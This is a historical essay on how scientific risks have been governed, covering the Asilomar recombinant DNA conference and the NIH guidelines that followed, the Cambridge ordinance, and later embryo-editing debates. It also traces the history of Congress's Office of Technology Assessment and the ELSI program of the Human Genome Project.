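The organizers limited the meeting to accidents. They knew many participants were worried about biological weapons, but excluded the subject because they expected it to cause alarm, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Their stated reason was that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large, secret biological weapons program in breach of that treaty, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

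The discussion also left out money. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg found out a few weeks before the meeting. According to Cobb, he was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a scheme to get rich.

The participants also set aside the genetic modification of people. On the third day they received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say in the decisions. They never formally discussed the letter.

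### From advice to a condition of funding

On February 28, the day after the meeting ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fredrickson released full guidelines on June 23, 1976. They set out four grades of laboratory, from ordinary benches for harmless organisms to sealed rooms with air locks for dangerous ones.

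Scientists followed the guidelines partly from professional duty and partly because they could lose their NIH grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson chose guidelines over formal regulations, which would have carried legal penalties. Scientists found guidelines easier to accept, and NIH could revise them more quickly as evidence came in. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly regulate research it was paying for. NIH did have a conflict of interest, but a regulator that did not fund the research would have needed a law to have the same power over it.

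The NIH could enforce its rules only on researchers who took its money. Fredrickson persuaded President Ford to set up a committee to bring other federal departments under the same rules, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. Companies were harder to bring in, and their compliance was probably largely voluntary. The National Library of Medicine states that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to make private laboratories comply, but this is hard to reconcile with other evidence from the time. A House bill, which Zimmerman describes in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, would have extended the NIH safety requirements to all public and private work for two years, and in 1977 Time referred to industry laboratories as previously unregulated.

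Even university researchers in San Francisco who were subject to the rules broke them during the race to clone the insulin gene, and Yi takes this as a sign that nobody was effectively regulating the technology. One known breach is weak evidence of how common breaches were, but this one happened in the field where the potential profits were largest.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Vellucci told reporters that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". The universities agreed to stop work that needed the second-highest level of containment while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. If the board could not produce rules that satisfied the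 city council, the city might ban the research altogether.

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn of 1976. On some evenings scientists explained their plans to people with no training in biology, and on others the board staged debates between supporters of competing safety rules. In February 1977 the city council voted unanimously for the resulting ordinance, as Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before*. It went beyond the NIH guidelines by creating a local biohazards committee and requiring regular inspections. Time magazine judged its standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, so it changed laboratory practice rather little. It mattered because a city ordinance, unlike a grant condition, applies to researchers regardless of who funds them.

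Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser give much of the credit to the ordinance, because it provided clear rules and won the public's trust. The ordinance may have helped, but a city with Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. Still, months of public argument did not drive the research away, though many scientists had feared it would.

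Similar boards met in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities. NIH and the universities were alarmed that every town might set a different rule, and some of them asked Congress for a federal law that would override local ones. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a law for a different reason. According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, he had complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. His 1975 bill for a commission to study such advances had failed.

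Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none became law. Some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists, and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Universities and scientists also lobbied hard. Harvard withdrew its support from one House bill after an amendment weakened the language on federal standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 opinion piece hostile to regulation, reports that 137 scientists at the nucleic acids conference in June 1977 signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's latest bill. By then they had a new argument, that the danger had been exaggerated.

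### Relaxing the guidelines

The first evidence for this concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, which laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, examined the question thoroughly and dismissed the idea that K-12 could easily become an epidemic germ. Curtiss, who had wanted tighter restrictions in 1974, wrote to the director of NIH in April 1977 to argue for looser ones.

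The second kind of evidence was experience. In January 1977, Singer told California legislators that nobody had yet shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism (*Testimony/California State Legislature*, 1977). Two more years passed without harm. In January 1979, NIH eased the containment rules for work with *E. coli*, set out procedures for further revisions, and handed much of the enforcement to researchers' own institutions. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people by then believed the early estimates of risk had been too high.

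As with Y2K, a few years without harm after heavy precautions prove little about how dangerous the research was. The later decades are much better evidence, because scientists have done most of the work under lighter rules. Berg wrote in 2004 that they had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. This record is weaker evidence about the experiments on the deferred list, such as cloning toxin genes, because those remained under tighter control.

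The people making the decisions also changed in 1978, when Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, had the advisory committee expanded to include members of the public and chaired by a former congressman. Fredrickson agreed reluctantly because he feared the public members would not understand the science, but he later decided that they had eased the political conflict.

The warning clearly changed decisions. Without the letter, several laboratories would have put tumor virus genes into bacteria in 1974, and NIH would have had no reason to write guidelines when it did. The warning probably had little effect on the outcome people feared, because there seems to have been no epidemic to prevent. The mistake led to a few years of delay and some expensive laboratories, but the harm was limited to that because NIH could loosen its own rules without waiting for Congress.

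### Two warnings without the lever

The physicist Leo Szilard tried something similar in 1939 with much less success. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. In spring 1939 he urged colleagues to stop publishing their results on fission. Some refused, because a physicist who waited might lose the credit. Szilard then proposed that they still submit papers to journals, so that the submission date would establish their claim, and that editors hold back any paper until it was safe to print. Some journals adopted the plan, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, but it was voluntary.

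The silence also had an unintended consequence, which Aidinoff and Kaiser describe. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist in Leningrad, and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the American journal *Physical Review*. They concluded that fission weapons were a serious possibility and pressed Soviet officials harder to act. The silence probably did not change much by itself, though, because scientists in at least five countries, including the Soviet Union, had already approached their governments in 1939.

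From 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, enforced secrecy, which Szilard's plan had no means of doing. Officials checked scientists' backgrounds, limited what each of them knew and controlled the materials. Soviet spies still infiltrated the project. Controls on American scientists could not bind the Soviet government, one of the parties that secrecy was meant to hold back.

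The biologists of 1974 had an easier task. They openly asked people to stop doing certain experiments, so rivals had no unexplained silence to interpret, and a competitor who ignored the request would have gained a publication rather than a weapon.

As *Trust in Science* points out, the debate over editing human embryos began much like the one over recombinant DNA, with informal talks, then a published call for restraint, then a larger conference. The new technique, CRISPR–Cas9, lets biologists cut DNA at a chosen place inside a living cell. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to try it on embryos intended for pregnancy. That December the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, with Baltimore as chair. The organizers declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with such use until the safety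 questions had been settled and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese government guidelines already forbade such work but carried no serious penalties. A few scientists abroad had known of his plans and had not stopped him. Provincial investigators found that he had raised the money himself and avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime.

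The 1974 moratorium held for seven months without any means of enforcement, so enforcement alone does not explain why Asilomar succeeded and the summit failed. The moratorium held among a small number of laboratories, mostly run by people who knew each other, and by 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR. The grant condition was useful afterwards, when many competing scientists had to follow detailed rules for years. It would probably not have stopped He, who was not relying on a public funder's approval. A criminal penalty might have stopped him, and his sentence has probably made others more cautious.

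### Did self-regulation narrow the debate?

Luis Campos, a historian of science quoted in Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025), says people remember Asilomar in three incompatible ways. Some see it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless interruption of good science, and some as an attempt by an elite to escape regulation.

Berg, who holds the first view, argues that the scientists won the public's trust because they raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests, and let reporters watch them argue. He defends the narrow agenda because the meeting had three days to deal with experiments that people were about to do, and gene therapy and modified crops were still far off. One of the four nonscientists who took part agrees that the meeting succeeded because it narrowed the question to safety, in an essay the Genetic Literacy Project reposted as *The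 Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

The historian Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) disagrees, in an article in *Science* that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced in part. He argues that Asilomar's legacy is an approach in which scientists govern themselves and the public is expected to trust them in return for future benefits. He says this may win acquiescence and protect scientists' freedom for a while, but has bred "reactive distrust" in the long run. Susan Wright, another historian, goes further in an email quoted in *Spineless Again*, an advocacy newsletter from Biosafety Now. She describes the meeting as a political event that served to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She says the organizers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses from the meeting.

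The record supports part of this criticism. Human applications were distant in 1975, but newspapers and magazines had been debating "human genetic engineering" for years, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* documents. Berg's account of public trust also does not fit easily with what came next, which included the Cambridge hearings, a lawsuit by Friends of the Earth and a dozen bills in Congress. Fredrickson himself describes about five years of recrimination.

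The claim about long-run distrust is much harder to assess. People have had other reasons to distrust biotechnology, including the conduct of companies and religious objections to some of its uses, and no broader meeting took place in 1975 to compare with Asilomar. A broader agenda might also have prevented any agreement. The participants barely agreed on containment in three and a half days, and there was no obvious body to receive their recommendations on a subject such as genetic screening. That subject gained a sponsor and a budget fifteen years later, when the US genome project set aside money to study its social consequences. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would almost certainly not have ended the Soviet program.

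Aidinoff and Kaiser's position falls between Berg's and Hurlbut's and fits the evidence better than either. They accept that the scientists' warning mattered, but argue that self-policing was a small part of a longer process in which city councils, citizens and federal officials also set the rules. Berg concedes that the Asilomar model would not work for embryo research or modified crops. He thinks only ordinary politics can settle those disputes, because people disagree about values and have money at stake.

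### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 Campos and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, held a four-day meeting at Asilomar for about 300 people on the future of biotechnology. They tried to correct the omissions of 1975. A fifth of the participants were younger researchers, and social scientists, policymakers, artists, activists and members of Indigenous groups also attended. The agenda this time included biological weapons, as well as the use of AI in biotechnology, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, against which people might have no defense.

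The participants could not agree on one statement, or even on one for each theme. They wrote nearly 30 short documents, called "entreaties", and discussed them online for weeks. The organizers published any that about 30 people, a tenth of the meeting, were willing to support, and 27 passed. They range from detailed proposals on engineered organisms to broad appeals for a more democratic kind of biotechnology. Two simply set out the arguments on each side of using genetic engineering to bring back extinct animals. The participants did not discuss some subjects, including the editing of human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organizers had specifically raised the virus experiments.

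Cobb, who took part, doesn't regard the lack of a conclusion as a failure, since the entreaties were meant to begin discussions. Still, the 2025 meeting has plainly had less influence than the 1975 one. The 1975 meeting had a single question that people could vote on, and an NIH committee adopted the answer the next day. The 2025 entreaties addressed scientists, funders and governments in general, none of whom had promised to act on them. The 2025 meeting also took place while the US government was cutting its spending on science, which weakens any influence that depends on grants.

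People regularly call for a new Asilomar when a powerful technology appears, including AI. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that such a meeting would be hard to repeat because gene-editing tools have become cheap and widely available. He also said that researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward. According to the South Seattle Emerald, another obstacle is that many biologists no longer discuss unpublished work openly because so much money depends on the results, while the scientists of 1974 could agree on a list of experiments to stop only because they knew what their competitors were planning.

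## Advice to a legislature: the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in Washington in 1974, the year of the biologists' moratorium, to warn Congress about the effects of technology. It lasted until 1995. The National Institutes of Health could make the Asilomar scientists' advice a condition of its grants, but OTA could only write reports and hope that lawmakers would use them. On a few issues they did, and a law followed. On many others OTA's influence is hard to trace, and its reports on missile defense made it enemies.

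### Why Congress wanted its own experts

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, developed the idea in the mid-1960s. He wanted Congress to learn about the harmful side effects of new technology, especially on the environment, in time to act. Many of his colleagues objected instead that most of the technical advice reaching Congress came from the executive branch, so the officials asking for money for a program also supplied the experts who vouched for it. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

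Opponents called the plan "technology harassment" and expected assessment to lead to regulation. The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that societies are too complicated for any committee to work out the effects of a technology, even a past one. He thought Congress should make polluters pay a fee instead. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, shows that Daddario and his allies responded by talking less about managing technology and more about giving Congress its own information. This argument probably won them the vote, but it also changed what the office would be for.

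Members of Congress were determined to keep control of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The original bill let the president appoint four people to the governing board, but Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress. The House then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. President Nixon signed it in October 1972, and OTA opened in early 1974 with Daddario as its director.

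### How OTA made a study

Under the 1972 act, a committee chair or the governing board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Most requests came from committee chairs. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, reports that OTA also required the most senior minority member of the committee to agree, to keep requests from becoming too partisan. The board then had to approve each study. It had six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party in each chamber, and its chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years.

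A small team of analysts then did the work, which typically took about two years and cost about half a million dollars. The team recruited an advisory panel that included people on opposing sides of the issue. The panel for a 1993 study of the cost of developing drugs included drug company officials, economists and activists. The analysts also held workshops, hired contractors and sent drafts to outside reviewers. About 2,000 outsiders a year contributed to OTA's work in these ways.

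A finished OTA report explained the problem and listed options for Congress with their likely consequences, but was not supposed to recommend any of them. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former assistant director Peter Blair says that only OTA's first assessment made recommendations, and that this was probably a mistake. Offering options suited OTA's board, which was split evenly between the parties, but one leading congressman complained to the New York Times that members needed "clear strategic advice" instead.

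Few members read the full reports. OTA printed one-page summaries, known as "Senator-sized", and one senator asked whether a summary could fit on an index card. John Gibbons, the director from 1979 to 1993, replied that it could, "only with very fine print".

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. From 1985 Congress capped the permanent staff at 143. The Congressional Research Service counts about 750 OTA publications, including shorter papers and workshop proceedings. A few hundred were book-length assessments, on subjects as different as coal slurry, hip fractures and Russian nuclear proliferation.

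### How requests crowded out early warning

The 1972 act gave OTA the basic job of providing "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of technology. It also created an advisory council of ten outsiders and the heads of two sister agencies. People who hoped that OTA would look far ahead expected the council to suggest subjects, but OTA's board bypassed it almost at once. Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts senator who chaired the board, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, to help a Senate subcommittee that he also chaired. The board went ahead without consulting the council, which was not due to meet for another month. Harold Brown, the council's chairman, left in 1975, complaining that OTA was working on immediate problems and neglecting the longer-term effects of technology.

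Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, tried to change this after Daddario resigned in 1977. He first stopped board members from placing their own aides on OTA's staff, a practice that had led conservatives to see the office as Kennedy's personal instrument. He and his staff then asked more than 5,000 outsiders for advice and drew up a list of priorities that included the supply of water and food, technologies for preventing disease, and educational technology.

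Accounts differ about why the list failed. Peterson remembered a quarrel with Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah who sat on the board. Hatch objected to the list because it called for a study of population growth and discussed contraception, and Peterson resigned in early 1979 to remove the source of the conflict. Blair describes a more general conflict over resources. Many board members chaired committees, and every study OTA chose for itself left less money and staff for the studies they wanted. Both accounts may be true, but Blair's is more informative about the office, because the chairs would have had the same objection to any list.

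Gibbons, who succeeded Peterson, compromised. He regularly surveyed the committees about their future needs and had the advisory council help OTA anticipate them, but the council could not start studies. Kunkle concludes that OTA had become an "on-demand advice mechanism". It could still look ahead, but usually only when a committee chair took an interest in a problem before it became urgent.

### From report to decision

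OTA's clearest success concerned lie detectors. A polygraph records bodily signs such as pulse and breathing while a person answers questions. In 1983 a House committee asked OTA how well the tests worked. The analysts reviewed all the published research but did no experiments. They found no scientific validity for using polygraphs to screen personnel for security. In criminal investigations the tests detected lies better than chance, but with error rates that might be significant. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the tests. Keiper gives OTA's findings a good deal of the credit.

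The question was narrow, researchers had already produced the evidence, and the answer bore directly on something Congress could restrict. But the law came five years after the report, so other causes may have contributed. Congress also followed the evidence only in part, exempting government agencies even though they do much of the security screening for which OTA found no support.

OTA influenced the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act differently. Committees in both chambers were debating changes to the law in the late 1980s. After OTA published its assessment, its analysts stayed available to both parties and ran models for them, for example to show how a proposed provision would affect a particular state. Senator Ted Stevens called this OTA's "shared staff" function. This influence is hard to check because it consists of answers to questions asked while a bill is still changing.

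The study of competition in electric power came closer to the foresight Daddario had wanted. In the 1980s nuclear plants were running far over budget, the country had too few transmission lines, and new ways of generating power would soon be available. A few utilities wanted competition, which in theory would cut costs considerably. The rest told John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that the industry would collapse.

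With some informal urging from the committees, OTA studied whether the electricity system could cope with more competition, and concluded that it technically could if the change was made carefully. Congress opened the wholesale market to more competitors in 1992. OTA could not tell members whether they should want competition, but it weakened the main argument that competition was impossible. The accounts of this episode and the clean air one both come from Blair, who ran OTA's energy program and so is judging his own department's work.

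OTA's work on missile defense went much worse. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper on the plan by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became secretary of defense. Carter considered only whether lasers and similar weapons in space could shoot missiles down, and worked without the usual advisory panel. He concluded that the chance of such a defense working as advertised was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation".

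The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly, and the administration accused OTA of exposing defense secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed that some OTA staff had put discrediting SDI ahead of balanced analysis. Gibbons asked three analysts to review Carter's paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage said these analysts were also unsympathetic to missile defense.

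OTA published a more balanced report in 1985, but it still gave SDI's supporters little hope. A third, in 1988, ran to about 900 pages in its classified version and concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for scaling back the program, but this use was mostly political, since they already opposed SDI. That same year Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted". The technical judgment has held up so far, since the United States has never built the shield that Reagan described, though it has also never spent what one would cost.

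### The staff review of 1993

In 1992 Gibbons asked five of his staff to examine the quality of OTA's analysis. They wrote *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993) for internal use, so they had less reason to flatter the office. They read 18 reports, two from each of OTA's nine programs. Program managers had picked these as good examples, so a typical report was probably worse. The reviewers also paid four former congressional staffers to grade 12 reports and interviewed 13 current staffers.

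Nearly everyone the reviewers consulted thought highly of OTA, and one outside expert called it the best policy analysis group in the US government. But congressional staff also wanted reports that were easy to use and arrived on time, and OTA did less well on both. The 18 reports averaged 254 pages, and about half had no index. Some took the reviewers days to absorb, but most congressional staff said they had time only for the summary.

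Reports took about two years, the length of a Congress. The reviewers give the average as 24 months in one chapter and 26 in another, and they warn that OTA kept poor records of starting dates. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took only about six months, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took only 15. Both had project directors who had run assessments before and already knew something about the subject.

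The reviewers found lapses of objectivity, most of them minor, in seven of the 18 reports by one count and six by another. In some reports, the analysts assumed that a policy was worthwhile and discussed only how to carry it out. One report was so one-sided that it could have passed for advocacy. The reviewers heard no complaints that OTA consistently favored either party, but only three of the 18 reports included options that would reduce the role of the federal government.

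These judgments about objectivity are less reliable than they look. The OTA reviewers and the former congressional staff had ten reports in common, and each group found lapses in five of them. They agreed on only four reports, two with lapses and two without, when they would be expected to agree on five by chance. Some complaints of bias may have been justified, but a reader who disliked a report could easily find a lapse in it that another careful reader would not see.

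The reviewers were also surprised to find recommendations, open or implied, in seven of the 18 reports. They judged that three had solid evidence behind them, while the other four seemed to reflect the staff's preferences. Many people at OTA believed that the 1972 act prohibited recommendations, but the act doesn't mention them.

The weakest part of the reports was the analysis of options. Eight of the 18 had little or no analysis of what the options would cost, how well they would work or what side effects they might have. Only nine compared the options with each other. Project directors most often said they had developed the options through staff brainstorming or "project director sitting and thinking". Congressional staff were almost unanimous that options were of little use without an analysis of their effects. This was a serious fault because the office offered options instead of recommendations.

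The reviewers then divided the reports by starting point. Thirteen began with a problem to solve, such as how to make cars use less fuel. Five began with a technology, such as the sequencing of the human genome (a project OTA helped Congress plan), and examined what it might do. The reviewers rated each report from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Part of the report | All 18 reports | 13 that began with a problem | 5 that began with a technology |
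|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the issue | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Options for Congress | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

If this difference is real, OTA was worst at the kind of study its founders had most wanted, since an early warning about a new technology usually has to begin with the technology. The reviewers suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to grasp than future ones. But they were cautious about the result, and five reports are too few to support a firm conclusion. *Critical Connections*, one of the best reports in the whole sample, began with new communications technology. It took about three years and offered more than 50 options, grouped by the goals Congress might choose.

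### How committees used what they read

Better options might still have changed few decisions. Weiss's interviews showed that committee staff used analysis mainly for political advantage. Weiss also found that staff valued information more when they knew and trusted its source and understood the source's political motives, which gave an in-house office an advantage over strangers with an equally good report. *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?* (Patashnik and Peck, 2014) cites Whiteman's 1995 study of Congress among those that found policy analysis to have little independent effect on what Congress decides.

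Patashnik and Peck think the conclusions about Congress drawn from studies of decisions are too harsh. Analysis may help members at several stages, from defining a problem to overseeing a program, and such studies will miss most of this. Analysis may also help Congress hold its own against the executive branch, which was the main reason members voted to create OTA.

OTA's record partly supports both views. Keiper quotes the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote that OTA did not visibly swing votes but helped committees frame issues and set the agenda. The staff review found several laws that strongly resembled OTA reports published up to five years earlier. Some reports persuaded Congress to do nothing, which leaves even less evidence of their influence.

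OTA's advice occasionally had a concrete result. In 1994 it examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It judged the upgrade sound, but thought officials had not worked out how the computers would improve services to the public. According to Keiper, Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars, more than ten times OTA's annual cost.

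### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, won both chambers for the first time in four decades. The next year they ended funding for OTA, which closed on September 29, 1995. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save it by moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed.

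Many leading Republicans thought OTA was too liberal, though they rarely said so in public. The missile defense reports had caused lasting resentment, and some people still remembered the arguments over Kennedy. But OTA had survived the worst of these quarrels. Republicans controlled the Senate when the first two missile defense reports came out, and Congress kept funding the office. A handful of conservatives tried to end its funding in 1993 and failed. Blair does not think the missile defense reports were the main cause of the closure. He has a reason to defend his former colleagues, but the timing supports his view.

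Critics also said, correctly, that OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who became chairman of the House Science Committee in 1995, said that it had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Julie Gorte, a former OTA analyst, answered that it dealt with termites in the basement, not the wolf at the door. According to Keiper, the National Academies, the country's leading source of scientific advice, regularly took longer than OTA, and Congress kept asking them for studies.

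Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House spending bill, argued that OTA duplicated other agencies. Members had made this objection before OTA existed. In 1972 H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, suggested giving its job to GAO, Congress's auditor. Keiper found little real overlap, because no other body covered the same range of technology issues and offered options instead of a single recommendation.

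On duplication, Kunkle argues that OTA had avoided trouble by answering requests and staying away from early warning, which made it look more like the other agencies that answered requests. The board's decision to control OTA closely in the 1970s probably helped it survive then, but it also meant that in 1995 OTA could not defend itself as the only body in Congress that looked for distant problems.

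All of these complaints were at least ten years old, so they don't explain why OTA closed when it did. But the election had changed the majority, and all the committee chairs, who were OTA's clients, had lost their positions. Ordinary members could not request a study on their own. About a third of the members were new, and most of them barely knew that OTA existed.

The new leaders also needed cuts that voters would notice. Closing OTA saved too little to matter to the budget, but it let them say they had eliminated an entire agency. GAO lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998 but stayed open. Congress probably closed OTA mainly because the leaders needed a symbolic cut and the agency lacked supporters, and members could cite the older complaints as reasons in public.

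### Successors and attempts at revival

Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, thought members could get advice directly from scientists. Blair, who later worked at the National Academies, heard the same argument from a congressman at a hearing in 2005. "What you really need, Congressman, is a house inspector," he replied, meaning an independent person who could check what all the experts were saying. For a while Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but the Academies' committees usually had to agree on one recommendation, which was less helpful to members who wanted to compare several options.

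Congress gradually gave part of OTA's work to GAO. In 2001 it allowed the agency to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO studied the use of biometric technology, such as fingerprint matching, at the borders. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments in about 18 years, whereas OTA at its peak had published 20 to 30 reports a year. In 2019, at the direction of Congress, GAO created a larger team for science and technology, which started with 49 people, with plans to grow to as many as 140.

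Congress could revive OTA without a new law, because it never repealed the 1972 act and would only have to provide money. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final budget left this out. The same year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, advised strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office. It did not evaluate a revival, partly because Congress had declined to attempt one for so long. It also found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. A new OTA would therefore have fewer of the readers the old one relied on.

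Blair would accept a new office or a team inside an existing agency, but he thinks GAO has not reproduced OTA's main strengths, such as peer review and access to outside advisers. GAO does consult outsiders, including 35 experts for the biometrics study. The two agencies are hard to compare because GAO's work grew out of auditing, which usually examines whether a program is working, while OTA studied what might happen if Congress acted.

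The technology team's budget now depends partly on disputes about GAO's other work. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, a cut of $200 million, or about a quarter. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) reports that the White House had been targeting GAO for investigating the administration's efforts to withhold federal funds. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a newer bill would instead raise GAO's budget by nearly 6%. A team inside a large agency is harder for Congress to close as a symbolic gesture than a separate office, but it can lose money because of an audit it had no part in.

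GAO has no specific legal authority for technology assessments and does them under instructions attached to spending bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, would write GAO's team into law for ten years at $13.4 million a year. That is well under half of OTA's 1995 budget after inflation.

Two of its provisions address weaknesses that hurt OTA. The team would have a standing duty to scan for important trends in science and technology. At the start of each new Congress, it would also have to tell members and committees which subjects it could analyze for them. In mid-2026 the commission was still looking for sponsors in both chambers.

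Britain has had a similar office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It serves both Houses, has a board of parliamentarians and outside experts, and, like OTA, does not recommend policies, but it works on a much smaller scale. Its best-known product is a briefing of about four pages, which a small staff writes with help from doctoral students on placements. Any member can use these briefings, so the office does not depend on a few committee chairs. But four pages leave little room for a full review of the evidence like the one OTA did on polygraphs.

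## Research on consequences paid for by the science budget: the ELSI program

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had clients in Congress but no secure budget. The program on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the Human Genome Project, by contrast, has received a share of a science budget for more than thirty years, but no official ever promised to act on its findings. It still helped shape a federal law on genetic discrimination, and it changed how scientists ask for consent to genetic research.

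### Watson's announcement

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and sequenced the human genome. Its American sponsors were the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, which had long studied the biological effects of radiation. In 1988, OTA and the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, each published a study that helped the government plan the project.

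*Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996) summarizes the social problems that both studies forecast. Companies might commercialize genetic science, institutions might use test results to stigmatize or exclude people, and social pressure might limit people's freedom to decide about testing. Neither study proposed that the genome project pay for work on these problems.

That idea came from James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and was about to run the NIH side of the project. At a press conference in October 1988, he answered a reporter's question by committing 3% to 5% of the budget to studying the project's effects on society. The congressional subcommittee that funded NIH had not asked for this and was skeptical, as were many scientists. One senior NIH official asked Watson in 1990 why he wanted to subsidize "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'".

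Juengst, who ran NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, suggests two motives. Many of the project's scientists had lived through the recombinant DNA debate and remembered it as a success for scientific self-policing. They also had an interest in preventing harm, because public anger over the misuse of genetic tests could have hurt their research.

The Department of Energy followed under pressure from Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, who told one of its officials at a 1989 Senate hearing that a set-aside would show whether the department was serious. The department then committed 3% of its genome research money. In June 1993 Congress passed a law requiring NIH's genome center to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on ethical and legal issues. The center had already reached 5% in 1991, so the law mainly prevented later directors from spending less.

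The funding requirement forced a science agency to pay for research on questions about its own work, but did not require anyone to use the findings. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, had applied directly to what grant holders did in their laboratories.

### The grants and the working group

Most of the money went to university researchers, who proposed their own projects and competed for grants under peer review. Most of the figures below come from *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The total for the 1990s comes from *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), by the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group (ERPEG), a panel that advised both agencies.

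| Fiscal year | NIH spending on ELSI |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million |
| Total to the end of 1999 | More than $58 million |
| 2016 | $18.9 million |
| 2018 | $21 million |
| 2020 | $22 million |
| 2021 | $23 million |

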